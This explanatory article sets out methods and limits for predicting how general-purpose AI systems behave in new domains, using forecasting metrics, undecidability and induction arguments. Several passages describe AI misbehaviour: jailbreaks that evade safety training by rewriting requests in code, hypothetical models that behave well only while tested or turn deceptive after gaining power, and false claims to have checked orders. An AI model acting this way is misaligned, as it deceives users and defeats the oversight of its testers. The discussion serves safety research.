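# Predicting the behaviour of general-purpose AI systems in new domains

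## What it means to predict an AI system, and what makes a domain new

A general-purpose AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, can be used for many kinds of task, including kinds its makers never specified. Developers test these systems on a finite list of questions and situations before release, and the public then uses them for things not on the list. Predicting a system's behaviour in a new domain means stating in advance what it will do there, precisely enough that the statement could turn out wrong. Some researchers write down assumptions about the system and use them to prove a limit on how badly it can perform. Most measure the system's behaviour where they can and extrapolate to where they cannot. Others argue that neither approach can succeed in general.

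### How a language model produces an answer

Most of these systems are built around a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The model takes in text, split into words and parts of words called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. In training, a computer runs the model on passages from a huge collection of text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters so that the right token would have received a higher probability. The "loss" measures the remaining error. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing text. The training distribution is the range of inputs used in both stages, with the frequency of each. Nobody writes down what the model should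 do with a particular question, so its behaviour cannot be looked up in a specification.

To write a reply, software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The pick is usually random. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the common rule: if the model assigns token *i* the raw score *z<sub>i</sub>*, the software picks that token with probability

$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

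where *T* is a setting called temperature. With two candidates scored 2 and 1, the higher one has a 73% chance at *T* = 1 and an 88% chance at *T* = 0.5. At temperature 0 the software always takes the top token, and one would expect the same question to bring the same answer every time.

A language model often gives different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature 0, where it always picks the highest-scoring token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes 1,000 runs of one open model at temperature 0 on a prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman, which produced 80 different texts. Computers round off when they add, so the order of the additions slightly changes the sum, and the order depends on how many other users' requests the server is handling at that moment. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, this tiny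 change can alter which one the model picks. All 1,000 texts agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so the texts first differed in wording rather than in fact. When the engineers rewrote the calculations so that server load no longer affected the order, all 1,000 texts were identical, though the model ran more slowly.

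### A model moved to a new job

An imaginary kitchen appliance shop uses a language model to answer emails about deliveries and refunds. The shop fine-tuned the model on two years of such emails, checked a few thousand replies and found 96% correct. Now the manager wants the same model to advise customers whose gas cookers have stopped working.

A domain is a family of tasks or situations that share subject matter, inputs and standards of success, and here all three change. The subject is now burners instead of orders, and the inputs are vague descriptions of smells and clicking noises. A refund reply succeeds if it matches the shop's policy, while repair advice succeeds if the cooker works and nobody gets hurt. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, points out that older single-purpose systems had bounded inputs and a fixed criterion of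 success, so a finding in one setting was informative about the next. No agreed criterion exists for much of what people now ask of general-purpose systems, which leaves nothing definite to predict.

Even the refund job can undergo a distribution shift, which is a difference between the inputs or circumstances at training or testing and those in use. Customers might start writing in clipped phone messages, which changes the inputs but not the right answers. Or the shop might cut its refund period from 30 days to 14, which changes the right answers to the same emails. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reports that language models tolerate mild shifts in input fairly well but can fail abruptly under severe ones, such as a switch to another language or to dense jargon. A change in the right answers may require retraining.

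Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured how much such drift harms performance. They took messages from WildChat, a public collection of a million user queries to OpenAI's models, and sorted them by date, type of user and place. They fine-tuned small open models on one slice of the data, then tested each on a different slice against the same model fine-tuned on data that matched that slice. The mismatched model lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the slices came from different groups of users. Another language model judged the comparisons. The percentages show how often the mismatched model's reply was judged worse, not how much accuracy fell, and a losing reply may still have been usable.

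It is hard to say whether cooker repair is new to the model, because its original training text probably contained repair manuals and forum threads. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes how hard it is to find inputs that are truly out-of-distribution, meaning outside the training range, for a model trained on so much text. The researchers got around this by training a small model from scratch on machine-written children's stories, which should contain no spelling mistakes, and then adding typos. Nobody can do that for a commercial chatbot. But a domain can also be new to whoever makes the prediction. The shop's 96% comes entirely from refund emails, so it would be a poor guide to cooker repair even if the model had been trained on every manual in print.

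Capability is what a system can do when it tries. Propensity is what it tends to do when it has several options. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) draws the same contrast. The shop's model may be able to work out that dirt is blocking a burner. Its propensity determines whether it then talks the customer through taking the burner apart or tells them to ring a gas engineer.

The two call for different mathematics, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, explain. More capability only ever helps, so the usual model of success is a rising curve, σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where θ is the system's ability, *b* the difficulty of the task, *a* the steepness, and σ an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. With a propensity there can be too much or too little. Offer a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of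 $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so an overcautious system takes the first, a reckless one takes the last, and only a system somewhere in between does best. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one, which makes success likely only when θ lies inside a band:

$$P(\text{success}) \propto \sigma(a(\theta-b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u-\theta))$$

In their experiments on six families of models, capability and propensity together predicted success better than either did alone. They deliberately made the tasks easy to make the effect of propensity visible, so the experiments don't show how much propensity improves predictions on hard tasks.

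### What one might predict

The shop's manager might want to forecast several different things. The exact wording of a reply is mostly unpredictable, and the manager has little use for it anyway. The manager can reasonably forecast a success rate of about 96% on next month's refund emails, if customers and policy stay as they are. Nobody can know the success rate on emails about cookers until somebody tests the model on some. The manager might also want to know how often the model does a particular thing, such as claiming to have checked an order when it has not. If that happens once in 5,000 replies, a sample of 1,000 will usually contain no case of it.

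When a new version of the model comes out, the manager may want to know whether such false claims will become more or less common. It is possible to predict this correctly with only a rough idea of the rate. Finally, the manager may want to know that the system will never cross a certain limit, such as giving a refund above £500. If the payment software rejects larger sums, this is the safest prediction of all, and it does not depend on the model's behaviour. But it is among the weakest if the only evidence is a clean test record, since a model that breaks the limit once in 20,000 replies has about a 61% chance of getting through 10,000 test replies without breaking it.

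The development of AI models is also predictable in some respects and not in others. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, published in February 2022 by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known statement of this split. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) observed that a model's loss over a broad range of text falls along a smooth curve (a "scaling law") as developers add parameters, data and computing power, while specific abilities can appear without warning. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. The two observations are compatible, they argued, because any one task is a small part of what the loss measures, just as a day's weather is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

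Ganguli and colleagues found another source of surprise in what people choose to ask a model. A games company fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found ways to make it discuss any topic. In their own experiment, the researchers had language models predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, a use they oppose. The largest model reached 63% accuracy, compared with 66% for COMPAS, an existing risk-scoring tool, and showed a similar racial bias. The model was not built for this task, and nobody would have known it could do it without asking it to.

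They chose their three examples of sudden jumps, in arithmetic, language understanding and programming, to illustrate the point, so the examples show that jumps happen but not how common they are. The broad picture has lasted, though. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still lists the benefit of more computing power among the regularities of neural networks, along with their tendency to forget old material when retrained on new material. It also reports that researchers still choose training settings largely by search and intuition.

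### Who predicts, and from what

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, first posted in October 2023, turns these distinctions into a framework for predicting how good a system's results will be, rather than what it will output. The framework calls the predicted quantity a "validity indicator", which can be any measurable outcome, such as correctness, safety or response time. It gives the example of six imaginary self-driving cars, each of which succeeds on 62.5% of trips. One car fails in no pattern that the road or fog explains. Another fails almost only on winding roads, and most people would prefer it because a passenger with a map can tell which trips to avoid.

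Formally, for a problem *i*, a system *s* and a user *u*, the unpredictability of the outcome is the lowest expected penalty that any predictor within a given family and budget can reach:

$$\mathbb{Q}=\min_{\hat p\in\mathcal F_b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[S(\hat p(V\mid i,s,u),\,v)\big]$$

Here *p̂* is the predictor's probability for each possible outcome *V*, *v* is what happened, and *S* is the penalty for the gap between *p̂* and *v*. Unpredictability under this definition depends partly on the predictor, since a better one may find a pattern where others saw noise. A system that always fails also counts as perfectly predictable, so the framework weighs predictability against performance.

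The predictor may be a person, the system itself or a separate model. The framework cites experiments in which people's sense of a question's difficulty tracked where language models fail, but people used it poorly when trying to spot errors. A system can report its own confidence, but someone has to run it first, and further training can make those reports less accurate. A separate predictor, or "assessor", learns from records of past successes and failures. In one test of GPT-3 on tidying up data, an assessor screened out requests with less than a 1% predicted chance of success. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers.

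A predictor can use features of the task, the system and the user. It can make its prediction before the system answers or, more easily, once the answer is available. It may also have to predict the behaviour of a system that nobody has built yet.

### How to score a forecast

A forecast should be judged against a baseline, a simple prediction such as "same rate as last time". *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives an example from a contest in which software agents hunted for rewards in a simulated arena. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), so lower is better. Always predicting the more common result scored 0.453. Using each agent's own past success rate scored 0.176, and a model given the agent's identity and three facts about the task scored 0.154. The model was far better than always predicting the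 more common result, but only modestly better than using past success rates. Even the best possible forecast can't always score zero. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, it scores 0.21 on average.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities or rates and the frequencies observed later. If a forecaster gives each of many emails an 80% chance of a correct reply, about 80% of them should get one. Calibration alone isn't enough, because someone who predicts 62.5% for every trip in any of those six cars is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a passenger.

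Researchers measure forecast errors for rare behaviours as ratios, because subtracting one rate from another can make a large error look small. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times, which for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 means a forecast of 15 or 6.67 in 100,000. The technical paper behind it, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), also reports the worst error for GPT-5.4, a forecast of 1.7 in 100,000 for a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times in 100,000. The difference is only 0.03 percentage points, but the forecast was wrong by a factor of 21. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the paper's method did no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same. It did beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least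 half.

Rank correlation ignores size and asks only whether the forecast puts things in the right order. Suppose the shop forecasts four faults, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| | Leaked address | Rude reply | False claim | Wrong refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 1 | 3 | 8 | 40 |
| Observed | 10 | 30 | 80 | 400 |

Every forecast is ten times too low, but the order is right, so the rank correlation is 1. The right order may be enough for someone deciding which fault to fix first or which of two models to buy. In a post on auditing with public chat data, OpenAI ranked its models this way, by how often each misbehaviour appeared in real use.

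### Directions in which a forecast can reach

Any forecast uses what has been observed to predict what has not, and it has to assume that some things stay the same. The smallest step is to more queries of the same kind, as when the shop checks a few thousand refund replies and then sends a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) takes this step using elicitation probabilities, the chance that a given query produces a specified behaviour, and assumes that future queries will resemble past ones. If the shop moves the same model from refunds to questions about cookers, the task changes. Developers who test a small, cheap model to learn about a large, expensive one are predicting across a change of model instead, on the same task. A forecast about later years can't assume that either stays the same, because the models do not exist yet and people may use them for jobs that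 do not exist yet either.

Training a model on one task can also change how it behaves on others. If the shop fine-tunes its model to sell more extended warranties, it may want to know whether the model will become more willing to mislead people about refunds, which nobody trained it to do. The last case is a system more capable than its forecaster. A forecaster who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would have to play as well as the machine, but a much weaker player could have predicted that it would win.

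## Arguments from computability and induction that prediction is impossible

Some researchers argue that no method can reliably predict how a general-purpose AI system will behave. Some rely on Alan Turing's proof, from the 1930s, that no computer program can answer certain questions about all other programs. Others rely on a point philosophers have made since David Hume, that observed cases never logically prove anything about unobserved ones. Unlike the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's proof about smarter agents, neither argument assumes that the machine is cleverer than its forecaster, so both, if sound, also apply to the appliance shop's email model.

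### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs stop and others run for ever. The halting problem is to write a single program, H, that takes any program and any input and correctly reports whether that program would stop on that input. Turing proved that H cannot exist. If it did, a programmer could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. D would then run for ever if H's output was "stops", and stop if it was "runs for ever". Given its own text, D would therefore do the opposite of what H predicted, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct.

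A yes-or-no question is "undecidable" if no program can answer it correctly in every case. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that any question about a program's behaviour, meaning the outputs it gives for its inputs, is undecidable unless the answer is the same for every program. His theorem applies to whether a program ever reveals a customer's address, but not to whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which is a property of the code that anyone can check.

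*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives a version of the argument about harm, which also makes it easy to see why Rice's theorem follows from Turing's. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether running it would harm people. Given any program *T* and input *I*, we could write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, so that *T* itself can't harm anyone, and then runs a routine that harms people. The new program does harm if and only if *T* stops on *I*, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same proof works for any other property that Rice's theorem covers if the harmful routine is replaced with a program that differs in that property from one that runs for ever and outputs nothing.

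An AI system is a program, and "will always behave safely" is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so no procedure can decide it for every AI system. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, reach the same conclusion with an argument closer to Turing's. They imagine a model that contains a copy of the safety checker, runs it on itself, and misbehaves only if the checker has judged it safe.

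### All programs and one program

Rice's theorem is about procedures that must work for all programs, but a developer usually wants to know about one model. For a single program, a correct procedure always exists, because either a program that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" gives the right answer. The developer still has to find out which, but Rice's theorem does not show that this is hard for any particular model. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves note that people can predict whether some programs will halt.

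Some true claims about even a single program can be unprovable in a given formal system, though. For example, a program could list every proof in standard set theory and stop if it finds a contradiction. If set theory is consistent, the program never stops, but a theorem of Kurt Gödel implies that nobody can prove this within set theory. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues from Gödel that any formal system rich enough to reason about a general AI will leave some true claims about the AI's safety unprovable. Such claims exist, but there is no particular reason to think the claim a developer cares about is one of them.

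Rice's theorem also applies only to checkers that always give a definite answer. A checker that may reply "unknown" can be right every time it replies "safe", but it will reject some safe systems. Engineers accept this limitation when they use formal verification, which means proving properties of particular programs. Alfonseca and colleagues mention its use in train scheduling but think it useless against a superintelligence, which would take the whole state of the world as its input. They also assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program. Their argument needs this assumption to extend the impossibility from programs in general to the superintelligence, but an operator who ran only programs the checker had passed would be working with a much smaller class of programs.

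### Finite but far too large

The halting problem does not arise for a single reply from a language model, because each pass through the network is a fixed number of additions and multiplications, and the software limits the number of tokens generated. If prompt length is also limited, the number of possible prompts is finite, and a checker could in principle try them all. Melo and colleagues describe this case as decidable but intractable, since an input of *L* bits can take 2<sup>*L*</sup> values.

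Suppose a model has 100,000 possible tokens and takes prompts of 1,000 tokens. The number of prompts is

$$(10^5)^{1000}=10^{5000}$$

A computer that had tested a billion billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10<sup>35</sup> by now. Most possible prompts are gibberish, and excluding them would still leave far too many to test. If only ten tokens made sense at each of 1,000 positions, there would be 10<sup>1000</sup> prompts.

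Settling a finite question doesn't always require checking every case. For example, we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even without adding up every pair. Melo and colleagues point out that many networks behave linearly within each of many regions of possible inputs, so a checker could go through the regions instead of the individual inputs. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no shortcut will always work, because checking a fixed finite system is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, and computer scientists generally expect that no fast method can solve all of those problems. But this is a claim about the worst case, as Gumbau Mezquita says, and many properties may be much easier to check.

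Agents are a harder case. An agent is a model run in a loop by software that feeds the model's output and the results of its actions back to it, and may let it write notes to files and read them later. With unlimited memory and time, a suitable model in such a loop could carry out any computation, and the halting problem would apply to agents as a class. Real agents run on machines with limited storage, so they are finite too, but this helps little in practice because one megabit of memory can be in 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> different states.

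### Building systems that stop

Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should give up checking arbitrary models and build systems that provably halt. The simplest device is a counter outside the model that ends the run after a set number of steps. Another is a built-in parameter that eventually forces the model into a final state, which no further input can make it leave. They also suggest giving the system a utility function, a score that it tries to maximise, in which the cost of running eventually exceeds any reward:

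$$U(t,s)=R(s)-\alpha e^{\beta t}$$

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s*, *t* is the time spent, and *α* and *β* set how fast the time penalty grows. If the largest reward is 1,000 and both constants are 1, the penalty exceeds it just before *t* = 7. The counter is a firmer guarantee than the utility function, which only stops a system that actually maximises it. Whether a system does so is another question about its behaviour.

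If a system always halts, a developer can add a "judge" program that inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a stock reply it accepts. The combined system then never gives a reply the judge would reject. The shop's payment software, which blocks refunds above £500, is a judge of this kind. Nobody knows how to write an equally exact judge for advice on gas cookers, and Melo and colleagues accept that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. They also say that halting makes the question of safety decidable but does not make a system safe.

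Even that is only true if the inputs are bounded, as they are in the neural-network example. A program could take a number *n*, run some other program *T* for *n* steps, and give a harmful output if *T* has stopped by then and a harmless one if it hasn't. This program always halts, but it gives a harmful output for some *n* if and only if *T* eventually stops. Anyone who could check all programs of this sort for harmful outputs could therefore solve the halting problem.

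Gumbau Mezquita argues that a checker can settle a safety question about one finite machine by exhaustive search, but not about all finite machines at once. This follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The complete record of any run that stops fits on a finite grid of times and memory cells, so deciding whether *some* finite grid holds such a record amounts to solving the halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita adds that a guarantee for only the machine in use would not be enough, because a system able to rewrite its own code could become a different machine, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a rewrite will preserve safety.

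The proof of this second result again covers all starting programs at once. It also assumes that the outcome of a rewrite depends only on what the old program did, whereas in practice it also depends on how the code was written. Gumbau Mezquita adds that self-modifying systems need not be unsafe. An engineer could still reject any rewrite that doesn't come with a proof, although this would limit how the system could change.

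### Running the system as the only way to predict it

The physicist Stephen Wolfram holds that for many systems, predicting what they will do takes about as much computation as running them. He calls this computational irreducibility. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to a million is reducible, because the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 replaces a million additions. Wolfram's best-known candidate for an irreducible system is Rule 30, which updates a row of black and white cells all at once. If a cell and its right neighbour are both white, the cell takes the colour of its left neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour. Starting from one black cell, the rule produces a pattern so irregular that Wolfram conjectured that no method can find the colour of the middle cell after *n* steps much faster than running the rule.

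Irreducibility is a limited obstacle to predicting a chatbot, because running the system often takes little compute. A shop that uses one can test a question on a copy of the model before any customer asks it. The shop can't do this for questions nobody has thought of, or for an agent whose next step depends on how people respond, since it has no copy of those people. Irreducibility also concerns exact details, and overall patterns can still be predictable. About half of the first million cells in Rule 30's middle column are black, and someone who had seen the first thousand could have guessed that proportion without being able to predict the colour of any particular later cell.

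*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) combines irreducibility with the halting problem to argue that misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with human values, is inevitable in any AI system expressive enough to be generally intelligent. It proposes letting agents with different aims keep one another in check. The inevitability of misalignment does not follow from undecidability alone. If no checker works for every expressive system, some safe systems will go uncertified, but they are still safe. In the paper's experiments, chatbots debated ten ethical questions while a person or other chatbots tried to sway them. The experiments measured how easily the chatbots changed their opinions, which has little bearing on whether anyone could have predicted the changes.

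### No free lunch

A forecaster who cannot work out a model's behaviour from its code has to predict it from the model's past behaviour. David Wolpert's 1996 "no free lunch" theorem applies to learning from such data. It states that if every rule that might have produced the data is equally likely, every learning method has the same average score on cases outside the data.

Suppose the right advice about a cooker depends on three yes-or-no facts: whether the customer smells gas, whether the burner clicks and whether the flame is yellow. That makes eight cases, and in each the right advice is either "ring an engineer" or "clean the burner". The manager has seen six of them, and all six fit the rule "ring an engineer if there is a smell of gas". Only one of the two remaining cases has a smell of gas. Each could have either answer, so four complete rules fit everything the manager has seen.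 The table scores two predictors on the unseen cases, one that follows the gas-smell rule and one that reverses it.

| Right advice: gas smell / no gas smell | Gas-smell rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer / clean | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Engineer / engineer | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Clean / clean | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Clean / engineer | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

A predictor that always guesses "engineer", or always "clean", averages 50% as well. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, count the rules in the general case. With *n* possible inputs, *k* possible answers and *m* inputs already seen, *k*<sup>*n*−*m*</sup> rules fit the data, and exactly 1/*k* of them give each answer at any unseen input. They also show that a learning method's past success, even on a hundred problems, doesn't help, because "which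 problem comes next" is itself a rule with unseen cases, so the same count applies.

The usual reply is to reject the premise of equal weighting. Equal weighting treats the right advice in each unseen case as the result of a separate coin toss, so the six seen cases carry no information about the other two. Nobody could learn anything in such a world, but that is no reason to think we live in one. If the manager gives the first row of the table a weight of 70% and the others 10% each, the gas-smell rule averages 80% and the reversed rule 20%. Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald also reject the sceptical reading of the theorem. They add that many learning methods take assumptions as an input alongside the data, and that such methods can be justified relative to those assumptions.

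The manager still has to find the right weights, and a preference for simple rules leaves much open. Ebtekar and colleagues show this using arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 18 that wraps round at 19. Suppose an unknown function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious rule, *f*(*x*) = *x*, maps 0 to 0. The rule *f*(*x*) = *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) also fits the three observations, but maps 0 to 9. The advice from statistical learning theory is to pick from a small family of rules, but each of these rules belongs to a family of 361, and the theory gives no reason to favour one family over the other.

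### Grue and "saferous"

The best-known version of this problem comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman in the 1950s. He called an object "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations support two forecasts for emeralds first examined after that date, one that they will be green and one that they will be blue.

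Goodman argued that "grue" seems artificial, because its definition mentions a date, only to people who start with the words "green" and "blue". He defined "bleen" as blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen", and would think green was the artificial one. Goodman concluded that people project "green" onto new cases because they have used it in so many past predictions, but this is more an explanation of the habit than a justification for it.

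Ebtekar and colleagues give an AI version. Let *E* be any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding once people use the system. "Saferous" behaviour is safe while *E* holds and dangerous otherwise. Because *E* holds throughout training, a developer who trains a model on safe responses has also trained it on saferous ones. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that most jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) work by making such a condition false. For example, if *E* is "the request is in ordinary language", a user can make it false by writing the request in code.

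But some conditions are much more plausible than others. A model would turn dangerous on a particular date only if training built in both the date and a second way of behaving, with nothing in the data to reward either. A model may answer a dangerous request written in code because its safety training never covered coded text. A forecaster who knows how the model was trained has good reason to worry more about the second case, even though both fit the data.

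### The ideal predictor

Ebtekar and colleagues think the best available answer to the problem of weights is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It treats every possible computer program as a possible source of the data. Each program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length, so shorter programs count for more. As data arrive, programs that predicted them well gain weight, and the forecast is a weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

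The guarantee comes from a short piece of algebra. Let *ν*(*x*) be the probability that one of the programs gives to the whole sequence of data *x*, and let *w* be its starting weight. The average, *ξ*(*x*), includes *wν*(*x*) as one of its terms, so it cannot be smaller than that. Measure loss as the logarithm of 1 over the probability a predictor gave to what happened. Then

$$\log\frac{1}{\xi(x)}-\log\frac{1}{\nu(x)}\le\log\frac{1}{w}$$

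A program with a weight of 2<sup>−20</sup> can therefore beat the average by at most 20 bits in total, however long the data is. Ebtekar and colleagues also give the predictor access to background information, such as everything on the web, so a program counts as short if it is short given that information. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better only if its code contains information about the data that the background lacks.

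This gives a principled reason to weight "saferous" below "safe". If it takes 20 more bits to describe *E* and the dangerous alternative, the ideal predictor gives "saferous" about a millionth of the weight of "safe". More training data will never change that ratio, because both descriptions fit the data equally well. The penalty could be small if the background information makes *E* very easy to describe, as it might for "while somebody is testing the model".

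Nobody can run the ideal predictor, because it would have to solve the halting problem. Its guarantee is only that no rival without extra information would do much better, so it may still predict badly. Even this guarantee fails when the score is the number of right answers. An adversary could then construct a sequence on which the ideal predictor gets every bit wrong, while either "always 0" or "always 1" gets at least half right. The theory also doesn't describe what a particular trained network will do. Ebtekar and colleagues cite evidence that modern networks lean towards short programs, but they call it preliminary.

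They suggest a more practical use for the idea. Image classifiers sometimes tell water birds from land birds by the background, and so misclassify a duck on grass. If the ideal predictor would make the same mistake given the same pictures, the fault is in the data, and a better algorithm would not help.

### Arvan's argument against safety testing

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, turns Goodman's problem into an argument that aligning AI is impossible. He summarised it in January 2025 in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American. He argues that people can put a language model in an endless variety of situations, but researchers can test only a few. A model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or it might have learned to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity, at midnight on January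 1, 2026, and then to lie. Every observation before that date fits both rules. The date has passed, but the same argument can be made with a later one. Arvan thinks that looking inside the model doesn't solve the problem, because that evidence also comes from a limited set of situations. He concludes that developers can never know that a model has learned the rule they wanted, and that society will have to rely on policing and incentives, as it does with people.

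The argument is right that such predictions cannot be certain, but this is equally true of predictions about everything else people rely on. Every inspection report to date on a bridge is consistent with the bridge collapsing at midnight on some future date, and a friend's honesty so far is consistent with the friend becoming dishonest then. Arvan's remedy has the same problem, because police and incentives are only useful if people who have responded to them in the past continue to do so.

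A defender could answer that engineers know why a bridge holds, whereas nobody knows why a language model behaves as it does. This is a much better argument, but a different one. Engineers' knowledge of steel also comes from a limited number of observations. If that knowledge is good enough for bridges, then knowledge of a model's training and internal workings could in principle be good enough for models. The problem is that people currently know far less about models than engineers know about steel.

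Arvan also argues that infinitely many misaligned rules fit any set of test results. But the number of rules that fit doesn't determine how likely training is to produce one of them, and treating them all alike is the same mistake as the equal weighting in the no-free-lunch theorem. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) uses counting to argue for safety instead. It concerns AI systems that only make predictions, and harms that nobody could bring about by chance. Such a harm would need many coordinated errors, so dangerous predictors are a tiny fraction of all possible predictors. The argument also assumes that training does not systematically push towards that fraction. The conclusion depends mostly on this assumption, which counting cannot establish.

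A model is worse than a bridge in one respect, because it may recognise that it is being tested and steel cannot. Arvan makes this point too, and says that models already give testers the answers they seem to want. "Behave well while somebody is checking" is a short rule that training could reward by accident, so it deserves far more weight than a rule about midnight on a certain date. But experiments are needed to find out how often models follow it, since no proof from Goodman's riddle can establish that.

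### What each argument rules out

| Argument | Ruled out | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Halting problem and Rice's theorem | A checker that always answers, and is always right, for every program | Proofs about particular programs, and checkers that sometimes answer "unknown" |
| Number of possible prompts | Testing every prompt | Proofs that cover many prompts together, and estimates from samples |
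| Computational irreducibility | Finding the exact behaviour of an irreducible system much faster than by running it | Running a copy first, and forecasting averages |
| No free lunch | Beating chance on unseen cases if all rules are equally likely | Learning from data when some rules are likelier than others |
| Grue, "saferous" and Arvan's argument | Certainty, from test results alone, about which rule a model has learned | Forecasts with stated probabilities, based on tests and on knowledge of how the model was trained |

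## Predicting a system from its goals and beliefs

When Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov in 1997, its programmers did not know which move it would make next. In their 2014 chapter *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain that the programmers could not have chosen its moves in advance. There are far too many chess positions to list, and a machine that repeated what its programmers thought best would have played no better than they did. But the programmers had good reason to expect its moves to lead towards a win. They based this prediction on the machine's goal and skill, so it applied equally to positions that had never come up in any game.

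Bostrom and Yudkowsky think engineers will have to reason about general-purpose systems from the systems' goals. A toaster's designer can picture what should happen inside it, and things go wrong when somebody does something the designer did not picture, such as putting a cloth in it. Nobody can picture every job people will give a general-purpose system, so its designers would have to define good behaviour by its consequences, such as nobody coming to harm, and then check that the system is trying to bring those consequences about. Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that this puts designers in an awkward position, like an engineer who has no idea how an aircraft will fly but promises that it will be safe.

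### Predicting outcomes without predicting actions

In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a weak chess player trying to forecast Kasparov's moves. The player can at least give low probabilities to obvious blunders. A computer then plays by picking each move at random, using the probabilities in the player's forecast. In any given position, the player's forecast is the same for both opponents, yet the player should expect to beat the computer and lose to Kasparov.

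Suppose the forecast always puts 5% on moves that look like blunders. Over a 40-move game, the random player has an 87% chance of playing at least one of them, and most will be as bad as they look. Kasparov occasionally plays such a move too, but usually for a good reason that the weak player has missed. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, makes the same comparison with Deep Blue. A surprising move by Deep Blue should make its opponent more confident of losing, while the same move by the random player should make the opponent more confident of winning. The opponent knows that Deep Blue picks its moves to win, which no list of probabilities for single moves can show.

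Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives an everyday example. A friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor does not know. With 20 junctions and three choices at each, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences of turns, and the visitor cannot predict even the next one. The visitor can still predict, without knowing the streets, that the car will reach the airport. This requires knowing that the friend wants to get there, can plan a route and knows the city well enough.

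A reader commented under the post that this is not strange. If somebody sets a thermostat to 20°C, the room's temperature is predictable, even though the times when the heating comes on depend on the weather. Such predictions can fail if the system isn't able to reach its goal. For example, the boiler may be too weak to heat the room to 20°C on a very cold night.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance. The forecaster treats something as a rational agent, works out what it wants and what it ought to believe given what it has encountered, and then expects it to do whatever would achieve those wants if the beliefs were true. One can predict an alarm clock without taking this stance, either from the physics of its parts or from its design, by assuming that it works as its makers intended.

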